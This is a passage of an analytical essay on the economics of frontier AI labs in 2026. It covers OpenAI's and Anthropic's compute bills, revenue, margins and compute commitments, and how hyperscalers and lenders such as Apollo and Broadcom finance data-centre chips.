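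OpenAI's plan implies much slower growth than the current pace. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* puts the company's total compute bill for 2026 to 2030 at $856 billion. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, the bill would reach that total by growing about 65% a year, whereas tripling every year would use up three-quarters of it by the end of 2028. Growth probably won't be steady, though. At 65% a year, the 2028 bill would be about $135 billion, leaving only $14 billion for serving customers if research took the projected $121 billion. The two projections fit together much better if spending grows faster than 65% a year until 2028 and then levels off.

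The projections depend most on the assumed growth rate, including how "half" is defined. Halving Anthropic's yearly increase from 300% to 150%, rather than halving its yearly multiple from 4x to 2x, would give $250 billion in 2028 instead of $160 billion. The starting point matters less. Anthropic will probably spend around $30 billion in 2026 as a whole, and using that instead of annualized third-quarter spending would lower its figures by 25%.

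Labs have more freedom to cut research compute than the compute that serves paying customers. Cutting customer compute loses revenue at once, while cutting research compute does no harm until the next model arrives late or turns out worse. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company could reduce its training costs but expects a strong return on them. If revenue disappoints, research compute is therefore where spending is most likely to fall below these projections.

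Slower growth in spending would still allow rapid growth in compute. If a dollar keeps buying 1.4 times as much compute each year, a lab that doubles its spending in a year gets 2.8 times the compute. It could double its compute by spending about 40% more.

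## Whether revenue covers the bill

Anthropic's compute bill rose nearly fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its revenue rose about twelvefold, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. Anthropic now roughly breaks even, while OpenAI still spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns.

### The two companies' results

Anthropic's amended prospectus reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The adjusted figure excludes two non-cash costs. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, identifies these as employee stock pay and charitable contributions, including about $2 billion under a donation-matching programme. The two results differ by $3.1 billion, so stock pay probably makes up most of the remaining $1.1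 billion.

It seems reasonable to ignore the donations, which have little to do with the cost of running an AI company. Stock pay is harder to ignore, because employees would want more cash without it and it costs existing shareholders part of their stake. Counting stock pay but not the donations gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The notes are loans that investors can swap for shares, so they become a bigger liability on paper when the company's valuation rises. Operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most, and notes that it had raised $141 billion by the end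 of June and still held about $132 billion. Interest on its cash also brought in more than $1 billion in the first half, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI's revenue grew by about half from the second quarter to the third, to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. That loss should be compared with Anthropic's adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, because both figures exclude stock pay. OpenAI's stock pay came to $2.6 billion, according to Life.ru's *Заработали $10 млрд, потеряли почти $11 млрд* (2026), and including it would bring the loss to $13.5 billion.

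OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter mainly blamed the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. The stall hardly affects 2026. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected actual revenue of about $35 billion for the year. OpenAI made about $22 billion in the first three quarters, and a fourth at the current rate would add $12.5 billion. The stall matters much more for 2027, when OpenAI's compute bill will be larger.

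### Why the revenue figures differ

Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that when a cloud company sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. American accounting rules allow both methods because the right one depends on which company is the main seller. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, Anthropic considers itself the main seller, while OpenAI considers Microsoft the main seller for sales through Microsoft's cloud.

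This explains why news outlets reported in September that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion. That figure came from an attempt to count its sales Anthropic's way, while OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) put the April difference at no more than $8 billion. Converting one company's figures to the other's method is difficult because the split varies from deal to deal, and 董 reports that investors who tried concluded they had too little information.

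Subtracting partner fees from revenue, instead of counting them as an expense, lowers revenue but doesn't change profit. Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year, to about a sixth of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Subtracting that $2.7 billion would reduce first-half revenue from $16.3 billion to $13.6 billion, but the operating loss would still be $693 million. Revenue per dollar of compute would fall from $1.82 to $1.52, so that ratio is unreliable for comparing the two labs.

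A fast-growing company's annualized revenue is far above what it has actually earned. Anthropic calculates its figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), a finance newsletter's reading of the prospectus. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the year was only $4.6 billion.

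### Margins on inference

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a lab is mostly inference. It excludes research spending. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's gross margin rose from 12% in the first half of 2025 to 85% in the first half of 2026, because revenue grew fourteenfold while serving costs slightly more than doubled. The calculation leaves out free use of Claude, which cost at most $640 million and would lower the margin to about 81%. Subtracting partner fees and marketing instead of free use leaves 66%.

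Outside estimates of the margin had been much lower, often 30 to 40%. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, inferred a margin of about 44% for the second quarter. These estimates don't fit the finding that only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute serves customers. A 40% margin on first-half revenue would mean serving costs of $9.8 billion, but Anthropic's entire compute bill was $8.95 billion. In the second quarter, the margin would have been 52% even if every chip had served customers.

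The low estimates were probably out of date. Anthropic's margin was minus 94% in 2024, and the company expected to reach 77% only in 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). Its margin must have passed through the 30s as it rose from 12% to 85%, perhaps in late 2025. A margin in the 30s does fit OpenAI, which had 39% in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI also has far more users who pay nothing. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and advertising brings in only $3 billion a year so far.

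Anthropic's 85% gross margin should also be read with some caution, because the company does not disclose how it splits its shared chips between research and serving customers. Counting more of the chips' cost as serving would lower the margin without changing the operating result.

The 85% is also an average, and Anthropic may earn much less on an additional sale. Serving a dollar's worth of requests cost it about 15 cents in the first half, mostly using capacity it had ordered long before. Compute rented at short notice can cost four times as much as compute on a long lease, which would raise the 15 cents to 60. If the sale goes through a cloud marketplace, the marketplace's fee takes roughly another third of the dollar, leaving Anthropic with almost nothing.

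### Whether a model repays its development

Operating profit counts all research compute as a cost, but it can make a lab's existing models look less profitable than they are, which is the opposite of gross margin's weakness. A lab's revenue this year comes from existing models, while its research spending goes largely into models it will sell later. When research budgets multiply every year, the accounts compare the income from a small earlier investment with the cost of a much larger current one. Defenders of the labs' finances therefore argue that each model can earn back its own cost while the company reports a loss because of spending on the next one.

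This argument depends heavily on how long a model sells. Suppose a lab called Birch releases a model every year and spends three times as much on each as on the one before. The first costs $1 billion, the second $3 billion and the third $9 billion, and Birch pays for each in the year before its release. Each month on sale, a model earns a sixth of its development cost, after the costs of finding and serving customers, until rivals catch up and competition wipes out its profit. During the third model's first year on sale, Birch is also spending $27 billion on a fourth.

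| Months each model earns money | Lifetime profit, first model | Second model | Third model | Birch's result in the third model's first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$0.3 billion | −$1 billion | −$3 billion | −$21 billion |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$18 billion |
| 12 | $1 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion | −$9 billion |
| 18 | $2 billion | $6 billion | $18 billion | −$6 billion |

Birch reports a large loss in every row, so you can't tell from the loss whether its models make money. If it instead spent only $9 billion on the fourth model, it would make $9 billion that year if each model sold for 12 months, break even at six months and lose $3 billion at four. The earlier losses were an investment in the 12-month case, but in the four-month case Birch loses money on every model, and slower growth only makes the losses smaller.

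The example also assumes that a model costing three times as much earns three times as much. If the third model earned only twice as much as the second, its profit over a 12-month sales life would be $3 billion instead of $9 billion, and over a six-month sales life it would lose $3 billion.

Anthropic's models sell for only a short time. Versions released between April and September 2026 brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. OnlyCFO doubts that Anthropic's gross margin is comparable with that of ordinary software companies, which can sell a product for years after developing it. Treating half of Anthropic's research and development costs as a cost of sales, a share OnlyCFO acknowledges is arbitrary, would reduce its first-half gross margin to about 55%. Treating all of those costs this way would reduce the margin to about 26%, before deducting partner fees, marketing and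 administration.

Even so, Anthropic's models seem to earn back their development costs quickly. The 55% figure implies that the company spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half. The recent versions brought in at least $13.6 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic kept 66% of that after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, as it did in the first half, it had $9 billion left, nearly enough to cover those six months of research and development. Margins were probably lower in the third quarter because of expensive short-term compute. If all $5 billion of that compute served customers, about $4.9 billion was left, and earning back the development costs would take two quarters.

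This estimate gives the new models somewhat too much credit, because many customers would have kept using the old ones if nothing better had come out. Sales life also means something different when a lab replaces its own model, because a customer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 still pays Anthropic, whereas Birch's customers could switch to another company.

OpenAI's figures support the argument much less. At its first-quarter margin of 39%, its third-quarter revenue would have left $3.9 billion after serving costs. The company spent $8.6 billion on research and development in a single quarter early in the year, which would take more than two quarters of such income to cover. Cheaper inference alone would not close the gap, because at that margin OpenAI's other costs came to nearly $15 billion, well above its entire revenue. The company needs much higher sales or a smaller research budget.

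### Cheaper models and capped budgets

Anthropic's fast repayment depends on customers continuing to pay a premium for its newest models, and those customers have a growing number of alternatives. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so other companies can run and adapt them. Sacra notes that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American providers run the newer Kimi K3 on US servers without keeping customers' data, which removes one common reason for avoiding Chinese models.

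Algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, so a follower with a limited budget can match last year's best model with much less compute than the leader used. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can reduce the compute further. The follower can therefore stay a fixed distance behind without matching the leader's spending. If last year's capability is good enough for most work, the leader's extra research earns money only from customers who need more.

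Anthropic may be earning money from competitors that distill its models. It estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. OnlyCFO believes most of this revenue comes from distillation by present or future competitors. If so, these customers are helping to shorten the time Anthropic can sell its own models. Enforcing the rules would protect the models but reduce sales.

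The leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI or Anthropic, so sales alone can't pay for research on the same scale. When another company runs one of their open models, much of the customer's money goes to that company, so a Chinese lab can push down American prices without earning much itself. This also leaves the lab with less money for its next model, which limits how closely it can follow American labs unless investors or further gains in efficiency make up the difference.

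American labs are cutting prices as well. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. Anthropic reduced the cost of a typical task by about 40% with Opus 5.5, partly through a lower price and partly through greater efficiency, and says this didn't hurt its margins.

Customers can also spend less. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of usage costs. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue. A customer on a fixed budget can also save money by switching to a cheaper Anthropic model. Sonnet 5.5 costs $10 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.1.

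So far, growth in usage has outweighed all of this. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Without the cuts, it would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Existing business customers, counting those who left or cut back, spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900, according to Financial Express.

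Demand has also exceeded supply. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers hitting usage limits and outages because Anthropic lacked servers. A company in that position can lose some customers to cheaper models and still sell everything it can produce. Sales in 2026 are therefore a poor test of whether the revenue will last, because they don't show how many customers would stay at today's prices if every lab had spare chips.

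OpenAI's recent stall suggests that revenue can stop growing after one disappointing release. Anthropic's growth has slowed too, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. According to Understanding AI, exponential growth may continue, or the market may be nearing saturation. TheZvi attributed Anthropic's slowdown to a period when its models compared less favorably with its rivals', and expected growth to pick up after the release of Opus 5.5.

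Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or roughly 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, revenue would nearly keep up with compute spending, which Anthropic's commitments imply will grow 2.4-fold over the next twelve months. If compute spending instead continued to grow fourfold a year, revenue per dollar of compute would fall from $1.72 to about $1 within a year, leaving nothing for salaries, partner fees or other costs.

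## How much compute to order before the revenue arrives

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times, because a data centre takes a year or two to deliver. A lab that grows several-fold a year therefore has to commit to a bill far larger than its present revenue before it knows what next year's sales will be. It pays for chips that bring in no money if it orders too much, and has to turn customers away if it orders too little.

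### Amodei's bankruptcy argument

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the danger of ordering too much compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Fivefold growth, or tenfold growth that came a year late, would also ruin the company. Amodei preferred to order enough compute to support hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue and accept that Anthropic might miss some sales.

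The $800 billion case assumes that a lab commits all its expected revenue to compute. Later in the interview Amodei gave a simplified model in which $100 billion of compute, half of it for customers and half for training, goes with $150 billion of revenue. In those proportions, a lab expecting $1 trillion would order $667 billion of compute and still have $133 billion left if it earned $800 billion. An error in the growth rate or its timing is much more dangerous:

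compute bill ÷ revenue = s × (g ÷ a)ᵈ

Here s is the share of expected revenue that the lab commits to compute, g is the yearly growth factor it expects, a is the actual growth factor, and d is the delivery delay in years. Suppose a lab called Cedar earns $10 billion a year and commits two-thirds of the revenue it expects to have in the year the capacity arrives. The last three columns show Cedar's revenue minus its compute bill in that year, before any other costs.

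| Expected yearly growth | Delivery delay | Committed yearly cost | Growth as expected | Growth factor half as large | Growth a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1 year | $20 billion | $10 billion | −$5 billion | −$10 billion |
| 3-fold | 2 years | $60 billion | $30 billion | −$38 billion | −$30 billion |
| 10-fold | 1 year | $67 billion | $33 billion | −$17 billion | −$57 billion |
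| 10-fold | 2 years | $667 billion | $333 billion | −$417 billion | −$567 billion |

If growth comes a year late, the compute bill is s × g times revenue, however long delivery takes. For Cedar, that is twice its revenue if it expected threefold growth and nearly seven times if it expected tenfold. To break even after such a delay, Cedar could commit at most a third of its expected revenue in the threefold case and a tenth in the tenfold case.

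A loss of this size doesn't have to bankrupt Cedar. With threefold growth and two-year delivery, its revenue would reach the expected $90 billion one year late, and it would again make a $30 billion profit. But first it would have to raise $30 billion, three times its revenue when it placed the order, from investors who couldn't tell whether growth was delayed or had ended.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, thought Amodei's caution was hard to reconcile with his forecast that AI would match "a country of geniuses" within one to three years. Patel argued that a lab with such AI could use any spare compute for AI research, and might need to if a competitor was buying $1 trillion of compute a year. Amodei replied that spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would bring only some gain, while a lab that was wrong about the timing by a single year would destroy itself. They disagreed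 mainly about how quickly extra research produces benefits.

### What the labs have committed

Since February, Anthropic has ordered compute on a scale much closer to Patel's. Its prospectus lists about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and another $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The $900.9 billion excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of planned spending under deals without fixed dollar amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

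Some of the contracts are much easier for Anthropic to leave than others. The table combines terms from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, and a note by Nick Patience.

| Supplier | Amount | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about $161 billion | a default |
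| Google | at least $121.3 billion | a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | about $110 billion | a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | a serious breach by Microsoft |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | depends on Nscale finding financing |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | Anthropic may end $34.9 billion of it because Lambda missed a deadline |

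An early November version of the prospectus put the total at $895.4 billion and classed $213.8 billion of that as conditional or open to termination, so about three-quarters was firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount falls due before October 2027, so almost none of the flexibility helps in the short run.

These figures allow a rough test of Amodei's argument on his own company. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its October rate of $80 billion a year, by the end of 2030 it would have taken in $340 billion and owed $522 billion on the listed commitments. Its other cash costs, at their third-quarter level, would add about $77 billion, leaving a gap of about $259 billion. To cover that gap, Anthropic had $132 billion of cash in September and raised another $81 billion by going public in November. It would still be about $46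 billion short, though probably not before 2030, and it could avoid that shortfall by dropping some of the conditional contracts. If revenue instead doubled once more and then stayed flat, it would roughly cover all the listed commitments.

A stall would probably do more damage than this suggests, because a lab with no money for new compute would fall behind and lose customers. Big Technology calls the commitments a leap of faith while businesses are sending more of their work to cheaper models. But Anthropic is much further from ruin than a lab that had ordered enough compute for tenfold growth.

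OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders piece together its commitments from suppliers' filings and company announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI at their maximum value, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The public documents don't give cancellation terms for $688 billion of this. The same count puts Anthropic at $671.5 billion, excluding most of its data centre leases.

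OpenAI has revised its compute plans several times. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once spoke of $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts. By February 2026, the company was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026). In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a projection of $750 billion, and an investor presentation that month projected $856 billion.

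The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion is probably smaller than it looks. Altman's figure works out to $47 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the higher estimates of what a gigawatt costs to build and equip. Data-centre owners pay that cost up front and recover it from OpenAI in rent, some of it after 2030. The projections also differ from the signed contracts, because OpenAI can plan to buy compute it hasn't yet ordered and some contracts may run past 2030.

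### The cost of ordering too little

Anthropic began 2026 short of compute. Its coding tool, Claude Code, had become a hit in 2025, and the company had to limit how much customers could use it. In December 2025, Amodei said that future demand was a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that Anthropic then signed dozens of contracts, some with former cryptocurrency miners, and looked into converting old coal plants. In April it promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. It expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027.

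New long-term contracts could not supply compute immediately, so Anthropic also rented short-term compute, using $5 billion of it in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributes its operating loss mainly to this short-term compute and its donation programme (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

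Anthropic pays about four times the price of a long lease for SpaceX's Colossus 1. If it paid the same multiple for this capacity, ordering in time would have cost about $1.25 billion. Ordering late then added about $3.75 billion to its costs in a single quarter, enough to turn an operating profit of about $3.2 billion into the loss of $567 million.

Ordering in time would have been a huge risk, however. At long-lease prices, all the compute Anthropic used that quarter would have cost about $6 billion. A year earlier, when Anthropic would have had to place the last of those orders, its quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion. It would have been committing to spend more than four times its revenue, which it could have justified only by forecasting close to the twelvefold growth that followed.

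The sales Anthropic missed for lack of compute don't appear in any accounts. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. Some of those limits came with the plans the companies had chosen, so the survey doesn't measure the shortage directly, but it suggests that the shortage continued after Anthropic's buying spree.

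A lab that wanted only to maximize its expected profit would order more compute than it expects to need. In Amodei's model, a dollar of compute for customers supports three dollars of revenue, so an extra dollar of compute is worth ordering if the chance that customers will use it is better than one in three. The risk of bankruptcy is a reason to order less, because a lab that fails also loses everything it would have earned later. A hyperscaler with large profits from other businesses can order closer to the amount that maximizes expected profit than a lab can.

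### What each strategy gained and lost

OpenAI ordered a lot of compute before it had the revenue to pay for it, and Amodei implied in February that some competitors hadn't worked out the risks they were taking. The early orders gave OpenAI capacity for research and for a huge number of free users. It also signed its largest contracts in 2025, before rents jumped in 2026, though it hasn't published the prices. But OpenAI still loses a lot of money, and its revenue stalled this autumn, when it had yet to pay for most of those contracts. Excess compute explains only part of the losses, since OpenAI also earns a lower margin on each sale.

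Because it ordered compute cautiously, Anthropic stayed near break-even and kept most of the money it had raised, but it also lost sales, annoyed customers and did much of its buying during a shortage. Its purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $314 billion nine months later. The two labs now have contracts of similar size, so Anthropic's early restraint protects it much less against a slump in 2028 than it did against one in 2026.

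### What softens a mistake

A lab with too many chips can rent some out. SpaceX had more than its own AI work required and leased the surplus to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces one of the lease agreements, which runs through May 2029. This worked because SpaceX had spare chips while nearly everyone else was short. If demand for AI fell generally, several labs would be trying to rent out chips at once. H100 rental prices fell until late 2025 even though demand was growing.

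Spare chips can also go to research. In Amodei's model, if customers wanted $100 billion of service instead of $150 billion, serving them would take a third of the compute and research would get the rest. The lab would break even instead of making $50 billion, but would train stronger models. However, Amodei expects sharply diminishing returns from research. Raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion buys a model only 1.4 times as large, which may not be worth the extra $20 billion. The extra research also brings in no cash by the time the bills are due.

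When demand is higher than expected, a lab can move chips from research to customers. Anthropic could move many, since most of its compute doesn't serve customers. Cutting research is less useful in a slump, because it saves money only on compute that the lab hasn't yet committed to buy or can rent to someone else.

Anthropic also limits its risk by delaying part of each order. In an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, it secures a building and power early but orders the chips only when it has a better idea of what it needs. Chips and the equipment around them make up most of the cost of a gigawatt of capacity, so Anthropic can put off much of the commitment. It still has to pay for the site, and some of its power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

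Finally, a lab can renegotiate. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI shrank to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). That plan was only a letter of intent, though, and a supplier with a signed contract has less reason to accept new terms. It might still accept them if it depended on the lab's survival, as Oracle may depend on OpenAI's.

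Flexible terms can also hurt the lab. SpaceX, like Anthropic, can end the contracts with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as the contracts allow, Anthropic would lose the capacity between April and the end of May 2027, months before most of the payments on its conditional contracts begin.

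## Who lends the money and what the lenders rely on

Someone has to pay for the chips and buildings before a lab starts paying rent. The hyperscalers used to cover most of this with cash from their other businesses. Their spending now exceeds that cash, so the rest has to come from bond buyers, private lenders, chip suppliers and stock-market investors.

### The hyperscalers' own cash

Companies usually spend their own cash first, because outsiders charge extra for the risk of financing a business they know less well. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* shows the cost of funding as a curve that stays flat while a company can pay from its cash flow, then rises as it needs more outside money. The hyperscalers reached the rising part in 2026.

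Epoch AI compared the five companies' capital expenditure with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. From mid-2023 to early 2026, capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. In June 2026, Epoch AI extended both trends and projected that capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of that year, or a quarter earlier or later depending on the years used for the trend. Columbia Business School professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, in a Brookings Institution paper quoted by Mint, also expected spending to exceed cash flow in 2026 for the first time.

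Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. Estimates for the second quarter were close to zero. The investment bank Jefferies put it at $7 billion, down from $60 billion two quarters earlier, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill*, while Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that it had already turned negative. In the third quarter, the five companies spent $230 billion and generated $199 billion, according to CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*, which puts free cash flow at minus $32 billion, compared with plus $61 billion a year earlier.

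Epoch AI's trends were right about the companies' combined total but too optimistic about some individual companies. Extending them put the point where investment exceeds operating cash flow in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of that year for Meta, but both already had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's was minus $9.07 billion, when analysts had expected minus $36 million, according to UA.News' *Alphabet reports negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion*. Only Microsoft still paid for its investments from cash flow. Oracle had the largest gap for its size. In the year to May it invested $55.7 billion and generated $32 billion in cash, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

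A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable. All five companies are profitable because their accounts spread the cost of a chip over its useful life, and they could stop the outflow by ordering less. But if both trends continued for another year, the five would spend about $390 billion in the third quarter of 2027 and generate about $245 billion. That quarter's gap would be nearly half of what hyperscalers are borrowing through bonds in all of 2026.

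### Bonds, private loans, suppliers and shares

Bonds are loans that investors can trade, and large, profitable companies can sell them quickly. Hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, as Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. They can borrow this much partly because they started with little debt. Ficenec (2026) reports in *Have delayed mega-IPOs intensified pressure on AI funding?* that Amazon's long-term debt fell from 35% of its shareholders' equity to 16% over the five years to the end of 2025. Amazon borrowed another $40 billion in March 2026 and $17.5 billion in June.

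Bond buyers have started to charge hyperscalers more. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports that the European Central Bank found hyperscalers' borrowing costs have risen relative to those of other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds. Debt for advanced computing made up about 31% of the bonds that financially strong companies outside the finance industry issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. Funds that limit how much they lend to one industry may eventually reach those limits.

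Private lenders are investment funds that lend directly to companies and projects, often with money from insurers. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that they will provide about $800 billion for data centres between 2025 and 2028. One of the largest such deals financed Hyperion, a two-gigawatt site for Meta. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint company borrowed $27 billion at 6.58%. The rate was at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, and the difference will add more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet, which protects its credit rating and share price.

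The lenders still depend on Meta. It rents the site for four years at a time and can leave at the end of each lease, but if it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed value, Meta has to make up the difference. A promise from an AI lab gives lenders less security. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported such large loans alone.

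Suppliers fill part of that gap because they gain when labs buy more. They invest in labs directly or promise to cover a lab's payments so that others will lend.

Share sales bring in money that a company never has to repay. Even Alphabet has used them, raising $85 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's IPO in November raised $81 billion, less than the roughly $100 billion it had hoped for when it published its prospectus, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The proceeds would cover all the compute payments due in the year after September, with about $10 billion left over. This protects lenders, because the money can absorb losses before Anthropic misses a payment.

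A company can't count on raising such sums whenever it needs them, because its share price tends to fall when its prospects look worse. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its third-quarter results. The European Central Bank estimates that US initial public offerings will raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025, and notes that waves of offerings have often coincided with stock-market peaks.

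### How investors paid for Anthropic's chips

In June 2026, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for Anthropic to use. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the deal with Blackstone and several banks. According to Epoch AI, a company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the loan, and the racks are collateral, so the lenders can get money back by selling them if the rent stops.

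The investors release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so the amount on loan stays roughly in line with the equipment that backs it. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

If Anthropic's rent repaid the full loan in five equal yearly payments at an average interest rate of 6%, the rent would be about $8.2 billion a year. That is a tenth of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026, but almost as much as its annualized revenue in November 2025.

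Broadcom, which supplies the racks, guarantees most of the debt:

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| Senior, A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior, B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The money from a sale goes to the senior investors first, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to about $29 billion. The junior investors get only what is left after the senior investors are fully repaid.

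The guaranteed A2 debt pays 2.75 percentage points less than the junior debt, but this gap overstates the value of the guarantee, because A2 investors are also repaid before junior investors. Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full $34.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the senior investors would recover their full $30 billion without Broadcom's help, while the junior investors would lose $2.5 billion. If the racks sold for only $20 billion, the senior investors would be $10 billion short and would need Broadcom to cover the loss. Calculating the value of the guarantee alone would require knowing the interest rate on senior debt without it. That rate is probably between 5.75% and 8.5%.

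Even the whole gap between 5.75% and 8.5% would make Anthropic's compute only slightly more expensive. It would raise the yearly payment on a five-year loan by about 8%, since most of each payment goes towards the chips. The guarantee therefore matters more for how much investors are willing to lend. They provided only 13% of this loan without a guarantee, and nobody knows whether they would have lent the other 87% on the same terms as the junior debt.

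### Google's support for five data centres

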